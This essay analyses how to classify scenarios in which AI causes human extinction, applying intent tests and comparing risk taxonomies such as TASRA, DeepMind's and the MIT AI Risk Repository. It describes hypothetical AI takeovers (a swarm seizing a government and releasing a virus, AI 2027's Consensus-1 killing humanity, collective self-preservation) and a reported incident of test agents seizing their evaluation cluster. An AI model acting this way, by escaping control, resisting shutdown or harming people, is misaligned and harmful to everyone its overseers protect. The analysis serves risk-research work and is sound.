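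Some of the early dates have now passed. In the story about robotics companies, AI companies learn to automate most of their research in 2025. By late 2026 this was under way but unfinished. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, a newsletter from that summer, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were emphasising how much their models helped develop new ones, and that the leading companies were racing to fully automate the process.

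In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues found evidence of rapid progress towards full automation, but were less sure how much it would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. In November, Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, still treated the automation of AI research as just starting, and expected it to bring much faster progress within a year or two. The story was at least a year early on this point.

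The takeover story has a mixed record. In it, public debate about AGI and how to control it intensifies in 2025 and 2026. That fits the alarm after Coxon's resignation, when, according to Axios, an esoteric debate became a "gut-level question" for lawmakers, investors and millions of other people. In the story, companies also sell AGI by late 2026, but Fist and colleagues describe AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity, which falls well short of doing all essential economic work.

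These errors in the dates do not affect the classification, since moving every date back by ten years would leave each story in the same class. They matter more to someone deciding which danger to prepare for first.

### Classifying a new scenario

Christiano warns that an out-of-control swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. He compares this with the "Hugging Face hack", in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. He thinks the main differences were that those agents did not see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

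A coup need not kill many people, so to become an omnicide the scenario needs a different ending. Suppose that the swarm takes over a government with the help of some people it has persuaded or paid. Other countries prepare to cut off the electricity to its data centres. To stop them, the swarm releases a virus meant to kill their soldiers. The virus spreads around the world and leaves only a few thousand people alive. That is almost everyone dead, so this is an omnicide, and the classifier can go through the list:

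1. *Was there an intent to kill?* Yes. The swarm meant to kill soldiers, and transferred intent covers everyone else.
2. *Did a state hold it?* No. The swarm controls a government, but no official ordered or wanted the release, and the other countries only meant to cut off the power.
3. *Did another institution hold it?* No. The company that trained the models may have been careless, but it did not intend to kill anyone.
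4. *Did individuals hold it?* No. The swarm's human helpers knew nothing about the virus.
5. The intent therefore belonged to the AI systems, and this is an omnicide by AI.

Small changes to the story change how it is classified. If one of the helpers hated humanity and had asked the swarm for a lethal virus, this would be an omnicide by individuals, even if the AI systems did all the work. If the swarm had designed the virus to give soldiers a week of fever and the virus had mutated into something deadly, the omnicide would be unintentional, despite the coup. In all three versions, shutting the swarm down before it took over the government would have prevented the deaths.

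## Testing the intent classification on hard cases

The swarm was easy to classify because the example stated who meant to kill whom. One can find where a classification fails by applying its rules exactly as written to cases that already seem settled, then changing a detail, a definition or the order of the classes and seeing which cases change class. Some cases should change class, because some details matter, but if nobody can give a good reason for a change, something is wrong with the rules.

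### The paper's own stories

Although Critch and Tsimerman wrote each of their five stories to illustrate one class, two are harder to classify than they look.

The introduction to the farming story states that nobody involved has the goal of killing humans. But when people revolt, the machines deliberately kill them "as pests". The rebels want to regain political control, and would presumably reopen the farms if they won. On this reading, the killings help cause the famine, and transferred intent would move the story to the AI class.

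The best reply is that the machines had to defeat the rebels but did not have to kill them. If the machines had jailed every rebel, the farms would still have closed and nearly everyone would still have starved. Criminal law similarly limits when an intent to harm one person carries over to another victim. According to *The Significance of Transferred Intent* (Westen, 2013), this depends on whether the other victim was reasonably foreseeable and whether the same kind of threat harmed them. A bullet that misses one man and hits another meets both conditions. The people who starved were foreseeable victims, but hunger is a different threat from the violence the machines used on the rebels.

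In the AI takeover story, people who accept the two AI systems as their government fight a world war against people who don't. Both sides intend to kill, and the human classes come before the AI class, so the story has to leave the AI class if the intent behind the war is also the intent behind the omnicide. The war does contribute to the omnicide, since the AI systems might not have been able to harvest anyone if their supporters had lost. But Westen's conditions again support keeping the story in the AI class, because the harvest is a new threat and results from a later decision in which the supporters had no part.

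Critch and Tsimerman suggest another defence when they describe the AI class as omnicide without "any human intention to commit omnicide". Nobody in the takeover story has that intention, but neither does any leader in the war over automated red lines, which is in the state class. A classifier needs to apply the same test to every story. It works better to test for any intent to kill, as in the decision tree, and to limit how remote a consequence can be and still be attributed to that intent.

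Both stories can be classified correctly by asking whether nearly everyone would still die if the disputed killings were removed and everything else stayed the same. The famine would still be an omnicide without the killing of the rebels, and the harvest, provided that the AI systems end up in power, would still be one without the deaths in the war.

The takeover story's classification depends on a death toll that the story doesn't give. It first has "a large portion of humanity" dying in battle, but later refers to "the few surviving humans". If "few" means a few million, the war had already killed almost everyone. The war would then be an omnicide in its own right, with human intent behind it, and the first-match rule would put the story in one of the human classes.

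The war over red lines raises a different doubt, about whether intent can transfer when the intended victims also die. The war is in the state class on the assumption that the governments meant their drones to kill at least some people in enemy countries, and those people die along with everyone else. In *Henry v. State*, the Court of Appeals of Maryland held that transferred intent covers an unintended victim even when the intended victim also died, rejecting the argument that an intent which has reached its target has nothing left to transfer. On that view, the war stays in the state class.

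### Changing the order of the classes

Since the first question has already split off the unintentional cases, the order of the classes matters only among states, institutions, individuals and AI, and only when more than one of them intended to kill. Reversing the order shows how much it matters:

| Who intended to kill | Class in the original order | Class in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| A government and its AI system | State | AI |
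| A government and a company | State | Institution |
| A lone terrorist and an AI system | Individuals | AI |
| An AI system alone | AI | AI |

Suppose a set of twenty scenarios includes eight in which only humans intend to kill, five in which only AI systems do, and seven in which both do. The original order puts five scenarios in the AI class, while the reverse order puts twelve there. A finding that AI systems were the killers in only a quarter of the scenarios would therefore depend as much on the order as on the scenarios. It is safer to record every party that intended to kill and to use the order only when a case must have a single label.

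The order could move two more of the original stories into the state class. In the one about robotics companies, a government attacks a company with military force just before another company releases its pathogen. The story moves if that attack counts as an intent behind the omnicide. In the story about terrorists, people die in the attacks "and ensuing conflicts". Suppose the plotters killed a third of humanity and the rest died in wars that governments then fought with one another. States would hold one of the intents behind the omnicide, and because states come first in the order, the classification would leave out the plotters, even though they had planned for everyone to die and succeeded.

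Critch and Tsimerman avoid this by specifying that a small group has the intent and that no state does. That is a sensible reading of their story, but it is a judgement about whose intent mattered most, which doesn't follow from the first-match rule.

### Intending deaths and foreseeing them

So far it has been clear whether the killers meant to kill, but often it would not be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates the problem with two bomber pilots. A terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. A tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that the bombs will kill the same number of civilians nearby. The terror bomber intends the deaths, while the tactical bomber only foresees them. A rough test is whether the plan would fail if the victims survived. The terror bomber's plan would fail, but the tactical bomber's would not.

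Lawyers draw the line between intended and unintended results in more than one place. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal law, people cause a result *purposely* if it is their conscious object to cause it, and *knowingly* if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2* gives the example of a children's rights advocate who blows up a factory that uses child labour. She kills the night guard knowingly but not purposely, because she is practically certain that the explosion will kill him but would prefer not to hurt him.

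Either state of mind is enough for murder under the code. Recklessness that manifests "extreme indifference to the value of human life" is also enough, as the text in Open Casebook's *Homicide* shows. A person can therefore commit murder under the code without intending anyone's death.

English courts instead broadened the meaning of "intent". The defendant in *Regina v. Woollin* (1998) had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The trial judge told the jury that they could find intent if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords thought this too broad and replaced the murder conviction with manslaughter. Under the stricter test they approved, a person intends a result he foresees as virtually certain, so the advocate intended to kill the guard.

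Critch and Tsimerman take transferred intent from criminal law, but if they also took this meaning of intent, their first example, the farming story, would no longer count as unintentional. In the story, many people accept the deaths as "an inevitable unintended side effect of industrial progress". No single landowner who closes a farm can be virtually certain of killing anyone, but a government that approved the closure of the last farms could be, and under the English test it would have intended the famine. Their unintentional class therefore requires the narrower meaning, in which only ends and means count as intended. They are free to use that meaning, since Lord Steyn observed in the same case that "intent" need not mean the same thing even in every part of criminal law. But Critch and Tsimerman don't state which meaning they are using, and the difference is large for AI systems.

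### An AI system that does not care

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the best-known argument that an AI system could kill everyone without hating anyone, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and in online supplements such as *Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that a superintelligence built with current methods could end up with almost any final goals, and that developers can't reliably predict or choose them. Whatever its goals, it would usually help the system to survive, gather resources, prevent rivals and stop people from interfering. Keeping humans happy and free would probably not be the best way to achieve any of its final goals, so the system would use the Earth for something else, and people would die.

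Yudkowsky and Soares sum up the danger as "not malice, but indifference". Soares told the Clearer Thinking podcast that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, objects that the book barely defends its assumption that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it long-term goals of its own. Lawfare's review finds three questions unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

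In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt accepts that a completely indifferent AI system would be fatal to humans, but doubts that one would be completely indifferent. He estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay its expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even a very slight concern for people might be enough to save them. He puts the chance that such a concern would exist and suffice at about 70%. Soares had already replied to this kind of objection in *But why would the AI kill us?*, arguing that making an AI system care a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Greenblatt's point about how little it would take to keep humans alive is fairly strong. Both sides are guessing about how likely the slight concern is, and a reader who commented on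 Greenblatt's notes put it at no more than 10–15%.

For the classification, the difficulty is that an indifferent system could kill people in several ways, and "side effect" describes only some of them. In the same essay, Soares mentions that an AI system might enclose the sun to collect its energy, leaving the Earth to freeze. It might also use living things, including people, as fuel. Or it might remove humanity to stop anyone from building a second superintelligence that could compete with it. The class depends on the method and on the meaning of "intent":

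| What the AI system does | If only ends and means are intended | If virtual certainty also counts |
|---|---|---|
| Expands without foreseeing that people will die | Unintentional | Unintentional |
| Encloses the sun, knowing that people will freeze | Unintentional | AI |
| Uses people's bodies as fuel or material | Disputed | AI |
| Kills people so that they can't build a rival | AI | AI |

The disputed case is an example of the *problem of closeness* in philosophy. The system needs the material in people's bodies, but its plan would still work if they could somehow live without those bodies, so by the rough test it doesn't intend their deaths. That conclusion is hard to believe. Delaney's *Two Cheers for “Closeness”* describes the general worry that what looks like an intended harm may turn out to be an intended neutral effect closely followed by a foreseen harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia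 of Philosophy reports that no clear solution has emerged.

This is awkward for Critch and Tsimerman, because their example of intentional omnicide by AI ends with machines harvesting people as "building materials and fuel". A test proposed by the philosopher Warren Quinn would resolve the problem. Quinn asked whether an agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves its purpose. Harvesting people meets this test, even if their deaths are of no use in themselves. Enclosing the sun does not, because the plan would work just as well if the Earth were empty. If "intent to kill" includes cases that meet Quinn's test, the harvesting example stays in the class of intentional omnicide by AI and enclosing the sun stays in the unintentional class.

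People who classify scenarios may also be biased. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. The encyclopedia's example is someone who diverts a runaway trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a track where it kills a workman. Readers may feel that this person intended the death, but not feel the same about someone who diverts it to save five people. Almost everyone disapproves of omnicide, so readers will probably find intent in too many scenarios. It helps to settle what the plan required before asking whether anyone intended the deaths.

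Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems took over, there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction. He attributes roughly 15 percentage points to industrial expansion, 5 to killing people in order to take or keep power, and 4 to an active wish to kill. Most of this risk could fall in the unintentional class if intent is defined narrowly, but nearly all of it falls in the AI class if virtual certainty counts as intent. Even the narrow definition doesn't divide the risk cleanly, because his figure for expansion includes killing people who "mildly get in the way", which may be deliberate.

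One argument for the narrow meaning here is that whether deaths are a side effect can affect what would prevent them. Greenblatt expects that a slight concern for humans could prevent deaths from expansion but would do little for people whom the AI system targeted or whose deaths were useful to it.

### When a company or an AI system has an intent

A terrorist who plans to kill everyone clearly intends to kill, but it is less clear what it means for a company to do so. Suppose an executive in the robotics story had acted alone in ordering the release of the pathogen, and the staff believed they were sending out a vaccine. The intent would belong to the executive, and the omnicide would fit better under individuals. If the leadership approved the release the way it approves other projects, and the staff knowingly carried it out, the intent belongs to the company.

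In a harder version, one team grows the pathogen for vaccine research, another fits sprayers to drones and a third automates the launches. The company releases a plague, but no employee meant to kill anyone. One could say the company intended the killing only if its established way of making decisions had selected it as an end or a means. Under that rule, this version is an accident. Someone who thinks a group can intend what none of its members intends may disagree.

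*AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, contains a case of this kind among machines, in which hundreds of thousands of copies of an AI system called Agent-4 work together. A single copy has no drive to preserve itself, because developers shut copies down all the time, but the collective tries to survive and expand for much the same reasons that human organisations do. A classifier who examined only single copies would miss the goal that later leads to humanity's death.

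Some people would deny that any machine can intend anything. If they are right, the AI class is empty and all its cases move to the unintentional class. The classification would still be exhaustive, but it would lump a machine that hunts people down together with a laboratory leak. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, avoid the question of consciousness by treating intent as a pattern of behaviour. They propose scoring a system from 0 to 4 on each of five features:

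- *purpose*, a stable objective;
- *foresight*, anticipation of consequences;
- *volition*, action that goes beyond what anyone prompted;
- *temporal commitment*, persistence over time and through interruptions;
- *coherence*, a consistent fit between means and ends.

The average gives a level from 0 to 4. A hypothetical system that drafts and revises contracts with little oversight scores about 3.0, or level 3. The drones in the war over red lines would probably score low on volition because they carry out fixed instructions. This supports attributing the intent to the governments. The social media system in the takeover story would score high because it decides on its own to bribe an employee.

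The scale has not been validated, and its equal weights can produce odd results. A system with no stable purpose but full marks on everything else would average 3.2 and reach the same level as the contract drafter. More importantly, the score measures how far a system behaves like something with intentions, and a contract drafter at level 3 has no intention of killing. To classify an omnicide, we would still need to know what the system was aiming at when people died.

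### The extinction ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has two endings, and humanity dies in the one where the race to build AI continues. A committee overseeing OpenBrain, a fictional American company, votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 despite signs that it is misaligned. Agent-4 then designs a successor whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. In 2029, this successor and its Chinese counterpart arrange what looks like a peace deal and build a joint system, Consensus-1, to replace them both.

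By early 2030, robot factories have filled the zones set aside for them. For about three months, Consensus-1 builds around people, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. It then finds the remaining humans "too much of an impediment" and releases a dozen biological weapons, which spread unnoticed until it triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill survivors in bunkers and submarines. Robots scan the victims' brains for study or possible revival, but this is still an omnicide because stored scans are not living humans.

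The scenario belongs in the AI class. The killing is a means of clearing the way for more factories, so it is intentional even in the narrow sense. The scenario also involves indifference, since Agent-4 cares about human preferences about as much as most people care about those of insects, but an agent can be indifferent to its victims and still kill them on purpose.

Human intent is harder to find. The American and Chinese governments built weapons to use against each other, but they made peace before using them. No one used Consensus-1 as a weapon either. In a comment on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo explained that humanity in this ending never figures out how to make AI systems loyal to anyone.

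Suppose that Consensus-1 had kept building until factories covered the farmland and poisoned the air, killing nearly everyone without anyone releasing a weapon. On the narrow meaning of intent, that omnicide would be unintentional, only because the system's final choice of method was different. The vote, the ignored warnings, the AI system's goals and the last good opportunity to prevent the deaths, years earlier, would all be the same.

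### Signs that a classification is failing

A classification of AI omnicides, whether or not it sorts by intent, probably needs repair if:

- one of its own examples fits a different class under the rules as written;
- a key word such as "intent" has to change its meaning from one class to another;
- people who agree on everything that happened still choose different classes;
- the totals change greatly when someone reorders the classes;
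- the class depends on a fact that nobody could discover in a real case;
- a detail at the very end moves a scenario, although the same safeguards would have prevented both versions;
- one class keeps collecting cases that have nothing else in common.

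## Sorting by who is responsible and what went wrong

Someone trying to prevent a catastrophe may care more about the mistakes that led to it, such as the ignored warnings in *AI 2027*, than about who intended to kill whom. Several schemes therefore sort scenarios by who built or used the AI system, or by what went wrong. All of them also cover harms much smaller than omnicide.

### Six types of responsibility

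In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell classify harms on the scale of a whole society by the accountability of the people who created the technology. A classifier starts with a harm that AI has helped to cause and answers up to five yes-or-no questions:

1. Is one unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, this is type 1, *diffusion of responsibility*.
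2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, this is type 2, *bigger than expected*.
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, this is type 3, *worse than expected*.
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, this is type 4, *willful indifference*.
5. Were they mainly acting for a state? If not, this is type 5, *criminal weaponization*. If so, it is type 6, *state weaponization*.

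Most of the stories illustrating these types describe harms far milder than omnicide. In the type 2 story, a company generates a large collection of hate speech to test its filters, but the collection leaks and gives bigots new insults. In the type 3 story, an email assistant learns that people accept more of its suggestions when it makes them nervous about giving offence, and after some years much of the population has become distrustful. In the type 4 story, employees warn that their company's software may be harming its users, but the company keeps putting off changes to its profitable strategy.

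*TASRA*'s questions concern only what the creators expected and intended, so a machine that decides to kill everyone has no type of its own. The outcome is classified as worse than expected if the developers thought the machine was safe, and as willful indifference if they knew about the danger and carried on. People who deny that machines can intend anything can therefore still use the classification. But it also means that a murderous superintelligence and a badly designed email assistant can be assigned to the same type.

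The wording also causes problems when a system's creators and users are different people. As an example of criminal weaponization, Critch and Russell describe someone adapting delivery-drone software so that the drones deliver explosives. But the fourth question, read literally, is about the software's original developers, who meant no harm. The simplest fix is to count anyone who modifies a system for an attack as one of its creators.

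### Fault trees

Critch and Russell took the structure of their scheme from safety engineering. In a *fault tree*, an engineer puts the failure to be avoided at the root and tests a condition at each branch, usually whether some part is working. Suppose a smoke alarm stays silent during a fire. The engineer first checks whether the battery was flat, then whether the sensor detected the smoke. If the battery was fine and the sensor detected the smoke, the fault must be further along, in the siren or the wiring. As long as the answers at each branch cover every possibility, the ends of the branches cover every way the alarm can fail, and each end shows what to repair.

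A chain of yes-or-no questions also gives each case exactly one type. *TASRA* doesn't need a separate first-match rule because the order of its questions has the same effect. If several rival gangs each built part of a deadly system and none was primarily accountable for it, the classifier would stop at diffusion of responsibility and never reach the question about intent. Engineers' fault trees can show that an accident required two failures at once, but a chain that gives each case only one type loses that information.

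Critch and Russell describe type 1 as a hedge in case the other five types, which all assume a unified creator, leave something out. Critch and Tsimerman's unintentional class also covers whatever fits nowhere else. Unlike that class, type 1 comes with a detailed account of how harm could happen without a culprit.

### The production web

That story begins when AI researchers publish an algorithm combining language and planning. Competing companies turn it into software that advises managers, who discover that it can do almost all of their work. Fully automated companies negotiate faster and sell more cheaply, so firms that insist on keeping human workers fall behind. At first this goes well for most people. Goods become cheaper, and some who lose their jobs receive enough severance pay to retire.

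Automated companies in materials, property, construction, utilities and freight then start trading with one another and with new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a *production web*, a closed loop that needs nothing from companies outside it. Each company pursues a mixture of profit, size, market share and status that its software learned by imitating human executives. Auditors find few records that humans can read, and even worried board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it.

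By the time everyone agrees that the web is harmful, people depend on it for their basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen begin to run out. In the best case, humanity shuts the web down and endures decades of economic disruption, perhaps with famine. In the worst case, people fight the companies or die before they can organise a defence.

Two competitive pressures push people out of production and consumption. Automation makes a company faster, and fast companies prefer to deal with other fast companies. Once people are no longer involved, the companies have no commercial reason to protect them. Critch and Tsimerman's farming story ends similarly, but its robots also acquire legal rights and votes.

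Critch and Russell offer comparisons to make the production web seem less strange. Some ants that feed on acacia trees lose the ability to digest anything else and end up protecting the trees. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped over a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. The crash is better evidence than the ants because it shows that software from separate companies can do damage that none of them planned. But people reversed the damage soon afterwards, whereas the production web requires a harm that builds up slowly enough for people to become dependent on its source. The ants are only an analogy for that process.

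Critch and Russell propose oversight of the whole system, which they compare to food regulation. A little lead in each meal can damage people's mental health without their noticing, so a public body has to test for it. Similarly, an auditor who examined only one company in the production web might find nothing wrong, so someone would need to monitor how computing systems interact across the world and check that humans could still shut them down.

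### When an exhaustive scheme is useless

Critch and Russell warn that a classification can be exhaustive and still worthless. For example, one could sort AI disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month, which would cover every disaster, but nobody would learn anything from it. They consider a classification useful only to the extent that it "reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions".

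*TASRA* does fairly well on interventions, since its types call for different ones:

- *Bigger than expected:* systems that predict and limit their own impact, and that allow for how many copies of them are running. A chatbot that sends one person to Central Park for lunch has given good advice, but a million copies doing so would fill the park.
- *Worse than expected:* systems that remain uncertain about what their users want and learn it from their behaviour. Deceiving a user would then spoil the system's own information.
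- *Willful indifference:* outside audits, and AI systems that auditors can understand.
- *Criminal weaponization:* program obfuscation, which means scrambling released software so that nobody can strip out its safety checks.
- *State weaponization:* AI mediators that help governments to reach agreements.

Some of these are much less developed than others. In 2023, obfuscation was still too slow to be practical, and Critch and Russell conceded that using AI to promote peace might have little chance of working.

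The scheme is also reasonably good at revealing risks. Most earlier technical papers on large-scale dangers focused on a single misaligned system, whereas the first question in the chain draws attention to cases with many systems and many creators. Other researchers had noticed such cases but had not always had a suitable category for them.

### A dangerous system or a dangerous situation

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, asked how an AI system becomes dangerous and whether this happens before or after its release. His two stages and four causes give eight pathways, with examples such as these:

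| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | An army builds a killer robot | A hacker makes a cancer-curing system maximise cancer |
| By mistake | Designers choose goals that disregard human safety | The system misunderstands a command |
| Environment | Scientists extract a hostile AI from an alien signal | A cosmic ray flips a critical bit |
| Independently | A system improves itself and develops its own goals | A system that has pretended to be harmless tries to take over |

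Yampolskiy considered AI that someone makes malevolent on purpose the most important danger, because its designer can deliberately include every other kind of flaw.

Critch and Russell object that this scheme is not exhaustive because it assumes a system's creators share one intention. In the production web, for example, the software comes from many companies with different aims, so there is no single intention by which to judge whether the outcome was deliberate or a mistake.

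Yampolskiy had noticed that a group of AI systems may be dangerous even if each of them is safe. But he put this danger under systems that go wrong independently after deployment, alongside machines that develop addictions and delusions. Although the production web could technically fit there too, a regulator who put it there would probably look for a defect inside the machines and overlook the competition between their owners, so the objection is a good one.

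Analysts in 2019 usually divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) thought that both categories focus on the last step in a chain of causes, so they examined the situation in which people build and use AI. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but it had detected the victim early enough for the car to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

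A risk is *structural* if changing the behaviour of one person or organisation would leave it much the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set off the snow. Technology can add to a structural risk while working exactly as intended. On one disputed account of the First World War, interlocking railway timetables meant that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped cause the war.

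AI could have a similar effect by making it easier to find an enemy's missile submarines. A government that feared losing its ability to retaliate might feel pressed to strike first, even if its motives were defensive. The resulting nuclear war would be a borderline case of AI omnicide if AI systems had helped to cause it but had not given an order or fired a weapon.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant structure to supplement the other two perspectives, not to be a third class. The Uber crash, for example, was an accident that also had structural causes. If structure is a separate class, people classifying cases have to decide how much incentives must contribute before a case belongs there, and incentives contribute to almost everything. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) partly solves this problem by listing race dynamics, accidents and indifference separately from its three classes, which are misuse,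 misalignment and systemic risks. A race between companies can then contribute to a case in any of the three.

The word "accident" is also contentious. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader took the post to be about unintended catastrophes caused by negligence, and placed these between accidents and misuse. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, commented that calling something an accident need not excuse anyone, since people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. *TASRA* classifies some of these cases better. If the creators foresaw a substantial risk and went ahead, it classifies the harm as willful indifference. If they should have foreseen the risk but didn't, it classifies the harm as merely worse than expected, which seems lenient.

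### Four sources of risk

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) distinguishes four sources of catastrophe. In *malicious use*, people deliberately use AI to cause widespread harm. In an *AI race*, competition pushes countries or companies to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control to them. *Organizational risks* are accidents caused by complex technology and the organisations developing it. *Rogue AIs* are systems that humans fail to control because the systems are more intelligent than humans.

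The causes are respectively intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal. These labels closely match Yampolskiy's four causes, except that his examples of environmental causes were cosmic rays and alien signals, while Hendrycks and colleagues mean rival armies and companies. Their meaning is considerably more useful, since governments can negotiate with rivals.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that failing to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. They imagine military leaders who see a 10% chance that automating their weapons will end in catastrophe and a 99% chance of losing a war if they don't automate. Leaders who regard defeat as a threat to their existence may accept the 10% risk, even though everyone would be safer if no country automated. The percentages are made up for illustration, so the example shows how a race could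 become deadly but not that races are the most likely cause of catastrophe.

Some historical evidence suggests that human judgement matters in such races. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile launch, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a false alarm. In Hendrycks and colleagues' story about automated warfare, no human is left to make that judgement. One system mistakenly detects an attack and retaliates, and the other side's systems respond before anyone can work out what went wrong.

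### Google DeepMind's four areas

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. They group risks by the safeguards that would help:

- *Misuse:* a user instructs an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- *Misalignment:* the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
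- *Mistakes:* the system causes harm without knowing that it will. For example, it overloads a power line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.
- *Structural risks:* harm results from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented it.

Shah and colleagues state that these areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to smuggle out a copy of it, and the developer would then need safeguards against both misalignment and misuse. Overlap does little harm here because a company can use both sets of safeguards at once, but it would be a serious fault in a scheme for counting scenarios or adding up their probabilities.

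This scheme defines "knowingly" broadly, so that an AI system counts as knowing whatever one could in principle predict from the system or its training, even if it can't put the reason into words. If it makes a normally harmless joke about death to someone at a funeral, that is a mistake, because nobody told it where the user was. This definition settles one of the cases that divided the intent classification. An AI system that encloses the sun, knowing that people will freeze, is misaligned if its developers did not want this, whether it intended the deaths or merely foresaw them.

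Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely. They leave out structural risks because these often require new norms or institutions, which are hard for a developer to create. This focus makes sense only if someone else is working on the remaining risks.

### The five stories under three schemes

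All three schemes in the table are older than Critch and Tsimerman's five stories, so the placements are interpretations of their definitions.

| Story | *TASRA* | Hendrycks and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automated economy abandons farming | Diffusion of responsibility | AI race | Structural risks |
| Automated red lines start a world war | State weaponization | AI race | Structural risks |
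| Robotics companies fight governments | Criminal weaponization | Malicious use | No clear place |
| A small group rehearses in simulated worlds | Criminal weaponization | Malicious use | Misuse |
| AI systems take power | Worse than expected | Rogue AIs | Misalignment |

The schemes treat the farming story similarly, because each has a category for harm that no single group causes. They disagree about the war over red lines. The drones are weapons that governments built to hurt their enemies, which suggests state weaponization. But no one government is accountable for all the fleets, so a strict reader of *TASRA* could stop at the first question and choose diffusion of responsibility. The classification affects the remedy. When every government has automated its defences, keeping weapons away from one dangerous government would not help much, but an agreement that bound them all might.

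The robotics story doesn't fit any of DeepMind's areas. Misuse and misalignment both mean harm against the developer's intent, but in this story the developer orders the release of the pathogen and its robots obey. The robots don't make a mistake either. The wider conflict is structural, but one company's executives could have prevented the release by deciding differently. A company planning its own safeguards may not consider that it could be the attacker, but a regulator has to.

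*TASRA* classifies the AI takeover differently from the other two schemes because it considers only the creators. The social media company thought its system had no goals of its own, so the outcome was worse than the company expected. Hendrycks et al. and Shah et al. treat the AI system itself as the adversary. The theft of the source code also counts as an organizational risk, but classifying it only that way would omit the system that planned it.

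None of the five stories belongs mainly under organizational risks or mistakes. Critch and Tsimerman did not illustrate, for example, a scenario in which an AI-run laboratory accidentally releases a dangerous virus. Comparing the schemes reveals that this risk deserves its own story, and revealing such risks is one of the two things Critch and Russell want from a classification.

### What the published lists cover

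There are now so many schemes that some researchers study the schemes themselves. The largest collection, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI Risk Repository, has grown from about 770 categories of risk in August 2024 to over 1,700, according to its *Repository Update* (2025). One recent addition, from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, divides risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. These four categories are close to DeepMind's, so the field may be settling on a standard set.

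Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, describe the collection in a paper whose latest version dates from March 2026. It covers 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The researchers adapted Yampolskiy's scheme and coded each risk by *entity* (who or what causes it), *intent* and *timing*. They had enough information to code 1,480 of the risks, with these results:

| Question | Answers |
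|---|---|
| Entity | AI 42%, humans 38%, both or unclear 21% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, unclear about 30% |
| Timing | After deployment 62%, before deployment 13%, both or unclear 25% |

The figures show how often documents list each kind of risk. If twenty documents list biased hiring and one lists an engineered plague, biased hiring gets twenty entries and the plague gets one. The figures don't measure how likely or severe the risks are, because Slattery and colleagues did not record that. They also haven't formally tested whether outsiders would code the same risk in the same way.

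"Intentional" is unusually broad here because it covers any expected outcome of pursuing a goal. It could include the famine in the farming story, so the repository's 35% and a count based on Critch and Tsimerman's classes would measure different things.

Slattery and colleagues also sort risks into 24 subjects, such as privacy, weapons and competition between developers, but the average document covers only eight. Just 7% of the documents include risks from several AI systems interacting, although such interactions are what make the production web dangerous.

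### Regulators, developers and researchers

A regulator will probably get most from *TASRA*, because its questions resemble those of an official investigation. Internal emails and test results can show whether a company made an honest mistake or ignored a warning of harm. Legislators choosing broad policies may prefer Hendrycks and colleagues, who pair each source of risk with proposals such as legal liability for developers or international coordination. Diplomats have more use for Zwetsloot and Dafoe, since a treaty can change the incentives of several countries at once.

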